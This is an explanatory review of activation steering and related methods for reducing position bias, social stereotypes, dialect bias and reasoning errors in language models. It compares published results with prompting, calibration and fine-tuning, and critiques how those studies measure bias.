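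Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, compared the two fixes on 12 benchmarks and 41 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For reordering, they used a scheme that needs only two runs and multiplies an option's probabilities in one order and in its reverse. This table shows their averages for questions with at least three options. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions for the right answer. The last column covers questions on which the model gives the same wrong answer in every order.

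| Method | Gap, in points | Change in accuracy, in points | Change in consistently wrong answers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The two fixes narrow the gap by similar amounts but change different things. Ok and colleagues show that, when every option appears equally often under every letter,

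unevenness of letter choices = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes when the options are reordered. The skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the option letters. PriDe reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate, because some questions stopped flipping while others started. Combining an order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips, but partly by making wrong answers consistent, so the last column rises more than accuracy does.

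PriDe subtracts the same preference on every question, so, like a constant steering vector, it can't cancel a preference that varies between questions. Ok and colleagues did not separate this cause of the remaining flips from others, such as errors in measuring the preference.

Reversal has a different weakness, which matters to the user whose model favours A. It swaps the options under A and D. Suppose the model adds 1 point to the logit of whichever option is under A. Over the two runs, the options that started under A and D each receive 1 point in total, while those that started under B and C receive none. This removes the preference for A over D but leaves a preference for the outer options over the inner ones, averaging half a point per run. Rotating the options through all four positions would remove that preference too.

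No published study appears to compare steering with reordering or calibration on the same questions. Adila and colleagues compared SteerFair with another steering method, and Gupta and colleagues compared their vectors with random directions, so neither study shows whether steering does better than reordering or calibration, which are simpler. Adila and colleagues also argued that calibration requires several runs for every question, but PriDe needs them only for a sample of questions.

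For option order, calibration is a sensible first step because it needs only a few unlabelled examples and can be undone by deleting four numbers. If accuracy matters more than speed, also rotating the options is probably worth the extra runs. A steering vector is worth building only if it improves on calibration and rotation combined.

Neither fix deals fully with hints. A fixed correction for each letter can't counter a hint that names a different letter in each prompt. Rotating the options would help if a hint named only a letter, since the hint would favour each option in turn. But if it named the answer, as in "I'm sure this is a billing problem", it would favour the same option in every order. The user could delete hints that follow a known format, but not ones scattered through customers' own words. Steering has a clearer purpose for those hints, but Gupta and colleagues' vectors left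 about 80–93% of the spoiled answers uncorrected at strengths that preserved at least 90% of the right ones.

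## Steering against social stereotypes

Most published trials of debiasing vectors deal with stereotypes about social groups. Some of these vectors push the model towards an answer that doesn't rely on the stereotype. Others weaken the model's internal representation of a person's gender or race, so it has less information to base a stereotype on.

### Pushing towards the neutral answer

*Shifting Perspectives* (Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, 2025) built eight vectors for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 2023 model, one each for age, appearance, disability, gender, nationality, race, religion and socioeconomic status. Each vector came from 300 pairs of BBQ prompts. Both prompts in a pair asked the same question, but one ended with the letter of a more stereotyped answer and the other with the letter of a less stereotyped one. The vector was the main direction of the differences between the paired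 activations. The researchers added it at layer 13 or 14 of 32, at a strength they had tuned on separate questions.

They compared steering with a one-sentence request for fair and unbiased answers, with fine-tuning on the same BBQ data, and with Self-Debias, in which the model checks several candidate answers for bias and returns the first that passes. The table shows the average change in points, calculated from their detailed results. CLEAR-Bias contains prompts about stereotypes that are designed to get around a model's safety training. StereoSet compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

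| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | +12.8 | +8.3 | +1.1 | −3.9 |
| Fairness prompt | +8.9 | +5.2 | −3.2 | −16.3 |
| Fine-tuning | +6.2 | +2.2 | +8.8 | −23.4 |
| Self-Debias | +3.3 | +1.6 | – | −9.7 |

Steering gave the largest average gains on BBQ and CLEAR-Bias and did the least damage to general knowledge. According to the abstract, it also improved on prompting and Self-Debias in all cases, but on BBQ's religion questions its accuracy was 58.0%, compared with 62.0% for Self-Debias and 65.7% for the fairness prompt. The religion vector also worsened the model's StereoSet score, from 87.6 to 83.5 out of 100.

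Steering beat fine-tuning in 12 of 17 evaluations, but the fine-tuned model was a weak baseline. It scored 27.3% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so fine-tuning had nearly destroyed its ability to answer such questions. More careful fine-tuning would probably have done better.

The gains from steering shrink as the test becomes less like BBQ. The three tests use different scales, so the one-point gain on StereoSet isn't directly comparable with the 12.8-point gain on BBQ. But the model fine-tuned on the same BBQ data gained 8.8 points on StereoSet, so a larger improvement was possible. The vectors may have helped less because they mainly make the model more likely to choose "cannot be determined", which is the right answer to half of the BBQ questions but isn't an option on StereoSet.

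### Steering only when a detector finds bias

A push towards "cannot be determined" does harm when the description settles the question. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, therefore add a detector and steer only when it predicts a biased answer. (They are not the Li and colleagues who measured position bias.) Their method has four steps:

1. Train a detector for each layer. It computes ŷ = σ(w·h + b) from the activation h at the last token, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A result near 0 means bias and a result near 1 means no bias. The training examples are BBQ questions, which count as biased if the model picks the stereotyped answer, and 10,266 MMLU questions, which all count as unbiased.
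2. Build the vector from 110 pairs of BBQ prompts, ten for each of 11 categories. The prompts in a pair share a question whose description doesn't settle the answer. One ends with the neutral answer and the other with the stereotyped one. The vector v is the average activation for the neutral endings minus the average for the stereotyped endings.
3. Choose the layer that gives the highest accuracy on 2,200 BBQ questions. This was between layers 13 and 15 in every model.
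4. When the model runs, compute ŷ at that layer. If ŷ is below 0.5, replace h with h + v. Otherwise, leave h alone.

The vector's strength is fixed at 1, so the user doesn't need to tune it. The next table gives accuracy on BBQ for six models, two of which have more than 10 billion parameters. The middle column is for a version that has no detector and therefore steers on every question.

| Model | No steering | Vector on every question | Vector with detector |
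|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32.2% | 39.3% | 46.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 41.3% | 55.5% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.2% | 59.8% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 62.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48.6% | 52.8% | 74.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 63.7% | 55.5% | 77.7% |

With the detector, accuracy rose by 11 to 25 points. Without it, accuracy fell below the starting level in three models, probably because the vector turned correct answers about a named person into "cannot be determined". One of these three results is doubtful because the middle-column figures for the two Vicuna models match to the second decimal on all three measures in the original table, which suggests a copying error.

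These gains may overstate how well the method works on new questions, because the researchers trained the detector and scored the method on the same set of 58,492 BBQ questions. Detectors trained on a single category, such as age, correctly classified more than 90% of held-out examples in that category but fewer than 80% in other categories. A detector could therefore miss kinds of stereotypes that its training data didn't cover.

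FairSteer also helped on UNQOVER, a separate set of questions whose descriptions don't give enough information to answer them. Accuracy in Llama-3-8B rose from 20.8% to 58.0%. But CAL, which uses patterns in a model's biased answers to create a debiasing prompt, reached 99.8% with the same model. CAL beat FairSteer in four of the six models on UNQOVER, although FairSteer had beaten CAL in all six on BBQ.

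FairSteer had almost no effect on CrowS-Pairs scores, which compare sentence probabilities, as StereoSet does. Before steering, the models assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in 68–71% of pairs, where 50% would be balanced. Steering lowered that share by 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points.

The vectors for different categories pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.90. Li, Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that models represent fairness in a similar way for every social group. But in every category, the pairs contrast a neutral answer with one that names someone, so the shared direction may largely represent a preference for not naming anyone. That would also explain why the vectors have so little effect on pairs of sentences.

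### Weakening the record of gender or race

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, looked for a direction that represents gender itself. They gave models sentences about people and asked which gender the text described. For each prompt, they computed

s = P(female words) − P(male words)

A score of 1 means the model is certain to answer with a word such as "woman", and −1 means it is certain to answer with a word such as "man". The method doesn't need labelled examples because it uses the model's own scores to sort the prompts into female, male and neutral groups. The researchers subtracted the average neutral activation from the others and gave prompts with stronger scores more weight in the averages. Then, at a single layer, they removed each activation's component along the resulting direction.

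The overall size of s, measured as a root mean square, fell substantially in all eight models. These are the results for the six small ones:

| Model | Before | After | After, with an ordinary difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
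| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Weighting the prompts made the largest difference in Llama-3.1-8B, where the ordinary vector hardly worked. But a lower score on this test can also mean that the model has lost a useful ability, which is recognising a person's gender when the text states it. The researchers replaced gendered words such as "she" with neutral ones in only half of the sentences, and most of the others still state the person's gender.

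Cyberey and colleagues ran a better test with Qwen-1.8B by checking whether the direction reduces bias on other tasks. In one task, the model filled in a missing pronoun in sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. Values along the direction correlated well with the model's bias (0.82), but removing the component along it corrected male-biased sentences too little. The neutral point had moved, and most of the new sentences had a positive value along the direction even when the model leaned towards "he". The correction worked better after the researchers re-centred the activations, using a third of the new examples, and raised the strength to 1.5. A strength of 2, which flips the component's sign, roughly reversed the biases.

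In the other task, the model completed sentences about a named person's job. Re-centring and steering narrowed the gap between women's and men's names for most of the job titles where it had been widest, such as "nurse" and "software engineer".

### An edit that worked on realistic job applications

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether models treat job applicants differently by race and gender. They took real CVs from IT workers, changed the names, and asked models whether to invite each candidate to an interview. Each prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination. In a bare version of the task, the warnings seemed to work, and the interview rates of Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in four open models of 12 to 27 billion parameters.

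The gap returned when the researchers added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture. In Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), it grew from 2 points to 11. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the differences reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference in the commercial models.

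Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the open models. They used short artificial scenarios to find one direction for race and one for gender. At every layer and every token, they set the activation's component along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and typically below 1. The edit worked even when the CVs had no names and the only clue to race was membership of a university's alumni group. The artificial scenarios looked nothing like the CVs, so these results are unusually good evidence that the edit transfers to new kinds of text.

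Choosing a midpoint also removes the need to know which group the model favours. A vector that pushed towards less stereotyped answers could have widened these gaps, because the models already favoured the groups that hiring stereotypes usually disadvantage.

None of the edited models was small. The smallest, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7 points on MMLU, while the other three lost between 0.1 and 1.1. When the components were removed altogether instead of set to the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks cite an experiment on small models by Nguyen and Tan, who erased race-related activity in Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. This reduced bias by about half, but the effect carried over poorly to prompts worded differently.

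### Best on every measure, but far from zero

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) examines dialect bias in six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. After the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six models preferred the continuation "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

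The researchers took 7,000 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard American English, and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations. They added this direction at four layers, pushing the models towards AAE. They chose the layers by disrupting the AAE words in the input, restoring the original activations one layer at a time, and finding where this did most to bring back a preference for the AAE continuation.

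One measure of the bias adds up the preference for standard English after both kinds of opening:

bias = [log P(S|s) − log P(A|s)] + [log P(S|a) − log P(A|a)]

Here s and a are the standard and AAE openings, and S and A are the corresponding continuations. A model that favoured the matching dialect equally strongly in both cases would score zero. Another measure is how often the model picks the AAE continuation over the standard one after an AAE opening.

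| Model | Log-probability bias, before | After | AAE picked after AAE opening, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 60.6 | 48.2 | 39.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 70.8 | 60.3 | 32.6% | 56.9% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 57.3 | 49.7 | 29.5% | 50.1% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 89.3 | 82.9 | 42.9% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (32B) | 68.9 | 60.8 | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1 (70B) | 34.9 | 27.6 | 41.3% | 65.4% |

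Steering gave better results than prompting, fine-tuning and a modified decoding method on every bias measure in all six models, but it reduced the log-probability bias by only 7–21%. The improvement looks larger when the model picks a continuation, because a small shift in probability can change which option is more likely. Even on that measure, an imbalance remained after steering. The models matched the dialect of an AAE opening in 50–66% of cases and that of a standard opening in 73–89%.

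Zero may be too strict a target for the log-probability measure, since written AAE is probably much rarer than standard English in training data. Readers also noticed the smaller change. Three native AAE speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations blind, and judged the steered one a better match for the dialect in 73% of cases and the unsteered one in 10%. The study therefore supports the claim that steering reduces this bias, but not that it removes it.

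Dialect also matters to the user who sorts complaints. When the models labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral, 13–48% of tweets got a different label in standard English than in AAE, even after the researchers set aside cases that the translation might explain. Steering made the labels more consistent, and agreement in Phi-4 rose from 74% to 86%.

### Prompts and fine-tuning as alternatives

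Siddique and colleagues found steering better than a fairness prompt on average, but other trials in small models are less favourable. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) had five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters write text about people from various countries. A larger model then graded each text from 0, for no stereotype, to 3, for a strong one. These are the averages across the five models:

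| Method | Stereotypes in the main test | Stereotypes not used to build the method |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.18 | 0.42 |
| Prompt naming the stereotype to avoid | 0.81 | 0.30 |
| Prompt that also asks for an explanation | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| FairSteer | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| BiasGym steering | 0.51 | 0.03 |

In the main test, FairSteer did worse than the simple prompt in four of the five models. It nearly eliminated bias on the unfamiliar stereotypes, although the models showed much less bias there to begin with. Islam and colleagues call this result surprising, and their experiment doesn't explain it.

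The paper's own steering method first trains one new token to stand for an imaginary country whose people fit a given stereotype, such as always being late. It then builds a vector from pairs of stereotyped and unstereotyped paragraphs. Because the method also uses the prompt that asks for an explanation, the fair comparison is between 0.75 and 0.51, and steering accounts for only part of the total improvement.

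Islam and colleagues also switched off the attention heads that contributed most to biased answers. Without any debiasing prompt, this lowered the average score from 1.18 to about 0.9. Switching off the same number of random heads lowered it to 1.03, roughly half the effect. Trials of steering against stereotypes therefore need a random-direction control too.

Putting worked examples in the prompt is another easy alternative to steering. Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, built vectors from models' own mistakes. For each question a model got wrong, they recorded its activation with the right answer attached and with the wrong answer it had chosen, then averaged the differences. Steering with these vectors raised the accuracy of three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten categories of BBQ questions by an average of 10.1 points. A full run took about 100 seconds on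 data-centre hardware. But steering alone was not consistently better than putting ten corrected mistakes in the prompt. Using both raised accuracy by about 3 points more than the examples alone, which suggests that the two methods work best together.

Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, compared four kinds of prompting with four kinds of training but did not test steering. On BBQ, prompting did better on average than training in all six open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they counted 52% of answers as free of bias without a correction, 60% on average with training and 78% with prompting. However, most of the training methods used StereoSet data, so their effects had to carry over to a new kind of question, while the prompts were applied directly to BBQ.

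The choice of prompt also mattered. In the same model, a warning about bias left the score almost unchanged at 53%, while having the model rewrite the question before answering it raised the score to 96%. It is therefore worth trying several prompts before building a vector, and testing them on realistic inputs, since the warnings in the hiring experiment stopped working once the prompt included details about the employer. Steering is most useful when no prompt works well on those inputs, or when combining it with the best prompt improves the results further.

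### Two ways a score can mislead

A model can lower its measured bias by declining to answer. On BBQ questions that the description doesn't settle, Li, Fan and colleagues use the standard bias score:

lean = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name someone) − 1

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × lean

Suppose a model answers 100 such questions. It chooses "cannot be determined" 40 times and names a person 60 times, following the stereotype in 48 of those 60 answers. Its lean is 0.6 and its bias score is 0.36. After steering, it chooses "cannot be determined" 90 times and follows the stereotype in 8 of the other 10 answers. The bias score falls to 0.06, but the lean is still 0.6, so the model is as biased as before when it does name someone.

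Fewer unfounded answers are an improvement, but the earlier bias may return whenever the model has to choose someone. The BiasFreeBench score is even more lenient, because it counts refusals as free of bias, along with answers that name the person the stereotype doesn't fit, even if nothing in the description supports that choice. A model that picked one of the two people at random would score 50%, close to Llama-3.1-8B's 52%. A model that refused every question about disabled people would score 100% on that topic but be useless to anyone who needed an answer. Including questions that the description does settle, as FairSteer's accuracy figures do, exposes this problem.

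A better score on multiple-choice questions also doesn't guarantee less biased writing. FairSteer raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BBQ by 19 points. But when the same model continued passages about social groups, GPT-4 graded the bias of its text at 19.4 out of 100 without steering and 19.2 with it. Vicuna-13B's bias score fell further, from 20.3 to 14.2, so the two kinds of test can give similar results. Still, a user who needs written replies should test steering on that task. Cui and Chen tested written replies by removing the answer options from the BBQ questions. Steering still helped, although accuracy was lower than with the options.

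Conversely, a biased decision can come with fair-looking text. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which changing the name to suggest a different race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender, so reading them alone would not have revealed the bias.

### How far a stereotype is a mechanical bias

When the description in a BBQ question doesn't give enough information to answer it, a stereotyped one-letter answer fits the definition of a mechanical bias. FairSteer's detectors provide some further support, because they separated biased from unbiased cases with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, well before the model would answer. That accuracy is somewhat inflated because the unbiased cases included all the MMLU questions, which are easy to tell apart from questions about social groups.

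Outside such questions, stereotypes are much less like a preference for option A. That preference can vary in strength between questions, but the letter is never a reason to choose an option. A stereotype depends on the group, the trait and the situation, and even its direction can change. Models that choose the stereotyped answer on BBQ may favour Black and female candidates when they screen CVs, so no single push in one direction can correct both biases. Details about the employer can also determine whether any gap between candidates appears at all.

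Social information is also sometimes relevant. In hiring, Karvonen and Marks wanted models to ignore race and gender, so they weakened that signal. In the dialect study, the models gave too little weight to how the user wrote, so the researchers strengthened the dialect signal. Before building a vector, the user with the complaints would have to decide whether to weaken or strengthen the signal. The category of a complaint shouldn't depend on the customer's name or dialect, but a reply may need to consider both.

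## Steering against errors of judgement, and in models trained to reason

Some biases look less like a preference for option A and more like a mistake in an argument. Psychologists first described these four in people:

- Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is. In a group of 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, a nerdy member is still probably a lawyer. Even if nerdiness is ten times as common among engineers, the chance that this person is one is only about 5%.
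- The conjunction fallacy means judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, such as "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" over "Linda is a bank teller".
- Framing means letting equivalent wordings change the answer, as when someone accepts an operation with a 90% survival rate but refuses one with a 10% death rate.
- The content effect means taking a plausible conclusion for a valid one. All flowers need water and roses need water, but it doesn't follow that roses are flowers. The same argument would make dogs flowers.

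These errors don't all fit the definition of a mechanical bias. The wording of a framing question and the plausibility of a conclusion don't affect the right answer, so a vector could in principle cancel their influence. In base-rate neglect, the description is relevant but the model gives it too much weight, so a vector that made the model ignore the description would introduce a different error.

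### Strong and gentle steering in two large models

Huang and colleagues' CogBias benchmark, from April 2026, sorts biases into four families. They measured these biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, but steered only the two open models, Llama and Qwen. The table shows the settings they selected for each bias family and the average reduction in the bias score.

| Family | Main test | Llama: layer, strength | Qwen: layer, strength | Reduction |
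|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Estimates and decisions in business scenarios | 15, 2.6 | 0, 3.0 | 27.9% |
| Information processing | Choice between two replies, in both orders | 10, 3.0 | 0, 3.0 | 28.4% |
| Social | Stereotypes in BBQ | 15, 1.7 | 10, 0.4 | 29.7% |
| Response | Order of options in opinion surveys | 15, 1.6 | 10, 0.3 | 26.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that judgement and information biases need strong steering in early layers, while social and response biases need only weak steering in middle layers. This describes Qwen fairly well, although layer 10 of 80 is not near the middle. In Llama, the strengths differ in the same way, but judgement biases respond best at the same layer as social and response biases.

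Prompts also affected the families differently. Telling the models to discount the bias made their survey answers much less dependent on option order, but lowered accuracy on the judgement tasks by 4.4 points. The survey result is another reason for a user whose model favours the first option to try a prompt before a vector.

The 26–32% reductions and the preserved ability reported in the abstract come from different settings. When Huang and colleagues tested Llama on 25 other benchmarks, they used a strength of 0.1, which reduced the bias by only 5–9%. For Qwen, they used strengths of about 2 against the judgement and information biases, and the model lost an average of 19.0 and 10.8 points, respectively, on the other benchmarks. In an early trial, a strength of 0.5 cut accuracy on ten easy questions, such as the capital of France, from 100% to 6.7%.

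Random vectors had almost the same effect overall as the learned ones. They did slightly better in three of the eight combinations of model and family, and none of the eight differences was statistically significant. Vectors built for one family also worked almost as well on the others. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are consistent with a general disturbance, though they still see a small advantage for the learned vectors.

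The scoring may be part of the reason. On the judgement tasks, an answer counts as biased if it differs from the model's answer to a neutral version of the question. If steering damages a model so badly that it always gives the same answer, the model will look unbiased.

### Plausible or valid

Syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, allow a cleaner test because each is either valid or invalid, and researchers can vary its plausibility separately. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested eight small instruct models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*.

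The researchers filled logical templates with related nouns to get about 16,000 arguments, and asked the models only whether each one was valid. Some valid arguments were absurd, such as the argument that if all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions.

The steering vector was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones, over 2,400 training arguments. The researchers added it at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers, and tried strengths from −3 to 3. These are the results on 2,400 other arguments, with no worked examples in the prompt:

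| Model | Accuracy, before | After | Content effect, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3% | 74.1% | 32.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.7% | 77.8% | 14.4 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
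| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

In Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-3B, steering at any strength failed to improve the ratio of accuracy to content effect. The reported gains in the other models are probably a little too high, because the researchers seem to have used the test arguments to choose the best strength.

The content effect in this table is the average of two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility. A model that called every argument valid would have a large gap of the second kind, even though it ignored content. Some of the improvement may therefore come from correcting a preference for one answer regardless of content.

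The results at different steering strengths support this reading. Negative strengths generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and positive strengths raised it on invalid ones. The best strength was 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B but −0.9 in Llama 3.2 1B. Adding a vector that represented sound reasoning should have helped both models, so this one seems largely to make a model more likely to answer "valid" or "invalid", which helps only when most of the model's mistakes are of one kind.

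Adding four worked examples to the prompt, as an alternative to steering, lowered accuracy in six of the eight models, most sharply in Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell from 78.3% to 40.6%.

The vectors had mixed effects on two other logic tests. On ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% in Qwen2.5-7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma 2 9B. On Rulebreakers, which contrasts strict logic with factual sense, accuracy fell in Llama and Gemma and stayed the same in Qwen.

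### K-CAST step by step

Since one sign of the strength helps with valid arguments and the other with invalid ones, the obvious next step is to choose the sign separately for each prompt. An existing method, CAST, can do this by comparing the prompt's activation with an average for valid arguments and an average for invalid ones. Valentino and colleagues suspected that averaging discards useful detail, so K-CAST keeps every example:

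1. Run the model on the labelled training arguments. Store each argument's activation with a label y, which is +1 if the argument is valid and −1 if it is invalid.
2. Run the model on the new argument and record its activation h.
3. Find the k stored activations most similar to h, using cosine similarity.
4. Add up their labels. If the sum is positive, set ŷ to +1. If it is negative, set ŷ to −1.
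5. Replace h with h − ŷαv, where v is the steering vector from before.

Suppose k is 5 and four of the five nearest arguments are valid. The labels add up to 3, so ŷ is +1 and the method subtracts αv, which pushes the model towards "valid". If four were invalid instead, the method would add αv.

In Llama 3.2 3B, K-CAST raised accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6% and cut the content effect from 17.5 to 4.0. CAST raised accuracy only to 81.0% and cut the content effect only to 15.7. But the accuracy gain of about 15 points comes from this one model. In Qwen2.5-3B, K-CAST left accuracy unchanged at 85.3% and lowered the content effect from 7.1 to 5.2, and CAST did slightly better on both measures.

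Calling this debiasing is also problematic. The model's task is to decide whether the argument is valid, but the vote in step 4 already predicts that from labelled examples of the same task, and K-CAST then pushes the model towards the predicted answer. Someone with the stored examples could use the vote and skip the steering. Valentino and colleagues compare K-CAST with CAST and with a constant vector, but not with the vote alone, so we can't tell how much the steering adds.

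The result suggests that Llama 3.2 3B's activations contain information about validity that its answers don't fully reflect. For the user with the complaints, a vote on the right category would just be another classifier. The method would be closer to debiasing if the stored labels recorded whether the order of the options had misled the model, and the vote decided only whether to correct for that.

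### Steering towards an argument without content

In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (February 2026), Maraia, Valentino and colleagues tried to remove the content more directly. They paired each syllogism with a version in symbols, so that "All flowers need water" became "All X need Y". They then trained a small network, called an Abstractor, for each of five or six neighbouring layers. Each Abstractor takes the activation for the worded argument and predicts a suitable activation for an abstract argument.

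Steering takes two runs. In the first, the Abstractors compute their predictions ĥ from the last token of the prompt. In the second, the method blends them into the activations:

h′ = (1 − αₜ)h + αₜĥ

The weight αₜ is zero for the instructions, then rises over the tokens of the argument to a maximum α, which usually worked best between 0.4 and 0.6. This intervention is more flexible than a steering vector because ĥ differs for every prompt and the Abstractors are nonlinear.

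Maraia and colleagues compared steering with fine-tuning and chain of thought on three small models. Their score multiplies overall accuracy by 1 minus the gap in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. A model with 80% accuracy overall, 95% when they agree and 65% when they conflict would score 80 × 0.7 = 56. The scores below are for English. Scores for uncorrected models are averages over three splits of the data, while scores for corrected models come from one of those splits.

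| Model | No correction | Chain of thought | Fine-tuning | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 98.8 | 98.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 88.1 | 94.8 |

Steering worked about as well as fine-tuning, and better in Mistral-7B. Chain of thought helped a good deal in Qwen and Gemma but left much of the bias in place. One model's output justified inferring "no birds are cows" from "all cows are mammals" and "some mammals are not birds" on the grounds that birds are not mammals. The premises don't support that conclusion without this outside fact.

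The comparison is somewhat unfair to reasoning, because the models were asked in the prompt to finish within a few sentences. They were also told to ignore plausibility, but still didn't do so consistently.

The drawback appeared on a multilingual version of MMLU, where the researchers separated factual subjects such as biology and geography from reasoning subjects such as formal logic. As the steering strength increased, performance fell sharply on the factual subjects but often held up better on formal logic. One would expect this from a method that suppresses what words mean. Maraia and colleagues suggest switching the steering off for tasks that need factual knowledge, but someone would first have to recognise those tasks.

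It's less certain that the Abstractors make the models reason abstractly. If they did only that, a steered model should do about as well on worded arguments as the unsteered model does on symbolic ones. All six models in the full study did better. Qwen2.5-7B got 83% of the symbolic arguments right without steering and about 95% of the worded ones with it. The extra accuracy probably comes from the Abstractors' training, which pulled each prediction towards abstract arguments with the same validity and away from those with the opposite validity. The Abstractors may therefore partly be classifiers that supply the answer, like the vote in K-CAST.

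Maraia and colleagues also trained separate Abstractors for valid and invalid arguments. When they used each argument's true label to choose which one to apply, accuracy reached about 100% in widely used languages. This mainly shows that strong steering can make a model give whichever answer the researchers select, because telling valid arguments from invalid ones is the whole task. Maraia and colleagues instead take it as proof that making this distinction is the only remaining difficulty.

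### The same kind of vector in a model trained to reason

All the models steered so far in this section were instruct models. Liu and Sreedhar ran the most direct test of whether steering also works in reasoning models, comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The two share an architecture, but DeepSeek trained the distilled model on reasoning texts written by its much larger model, R1.

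The benchmark has 470 items covering 11 kinds of bias, including base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy and framing. It measures how often a model gives the "lure", the wrong answer that the bias suggests. Llama gave the lure 33.2% of the time, and R1-Distill, which is trained to reason, gave it 25.5% of the time. R1-Distill remained highly vulnerable on base-rate and conjunction items, so reasoning training left some bias that a steering vector might correct.

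The steering experiment used the three most vulnerable categories. Its steering vector was the direction of a linear probe trained on activations from before the model began its reply, and this vector was added throughout the reply. In Llama, the lure rate fell steadily from 69% at a strength of −5 to 31% at +5, a drop of 37.5 points before rounding, with no incoherent replies.

This is stronger evidence than the fall in bias in CogBias, because a vector that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to raise the lure rate when steering in one direction and lower it steadily in the other. At +5, the model still gave the lure on nearly a third of the items. A lower lure rate also doesn't guarantee more correct answers, since the model can give a different wrong answer instead. Liu and Sreedhar note this and analyse accuracy separately.

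In R1-Distill, the same procedure had no stable effect at any of the four layers tested, including the one where the probe worked best. The lure rate varied slightly, with a range of 5.0 points at layer 31, but it didn't consistently rise or fall as the steering strength changed. The probe could still separate biased from unbiased cases, even though the vector couldn't control the bias.

The result may not apply to, or matter for, every reasoning model. In OLMo-3 32B, the lure rate was 19.6% for the instruct version and 0.4% for the reasoning version, which leaves almost nothing for a vector to remove. But that model is well above 10 billion parameters, and *The Long Road to the Same Answer* found that more reasoning does not reliably reduce bias. Users therefore have to measure the bias in their own reasoning model before steering it.

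### Why the vector may have failed

One possibility is that the reasoning text outweighs the effect of steering, just as it can outweigh a bias. In an instruct model that answers quickly, a small shift in the answer scores can decide the outcome, but a reasoning model first writes hundreds of tokens, and its final answer depends heavily on them.

This would fit with Dang and colleagues' description of early guesses that later reasoning can contradict, and with Cox and colleagues' finding that steering rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

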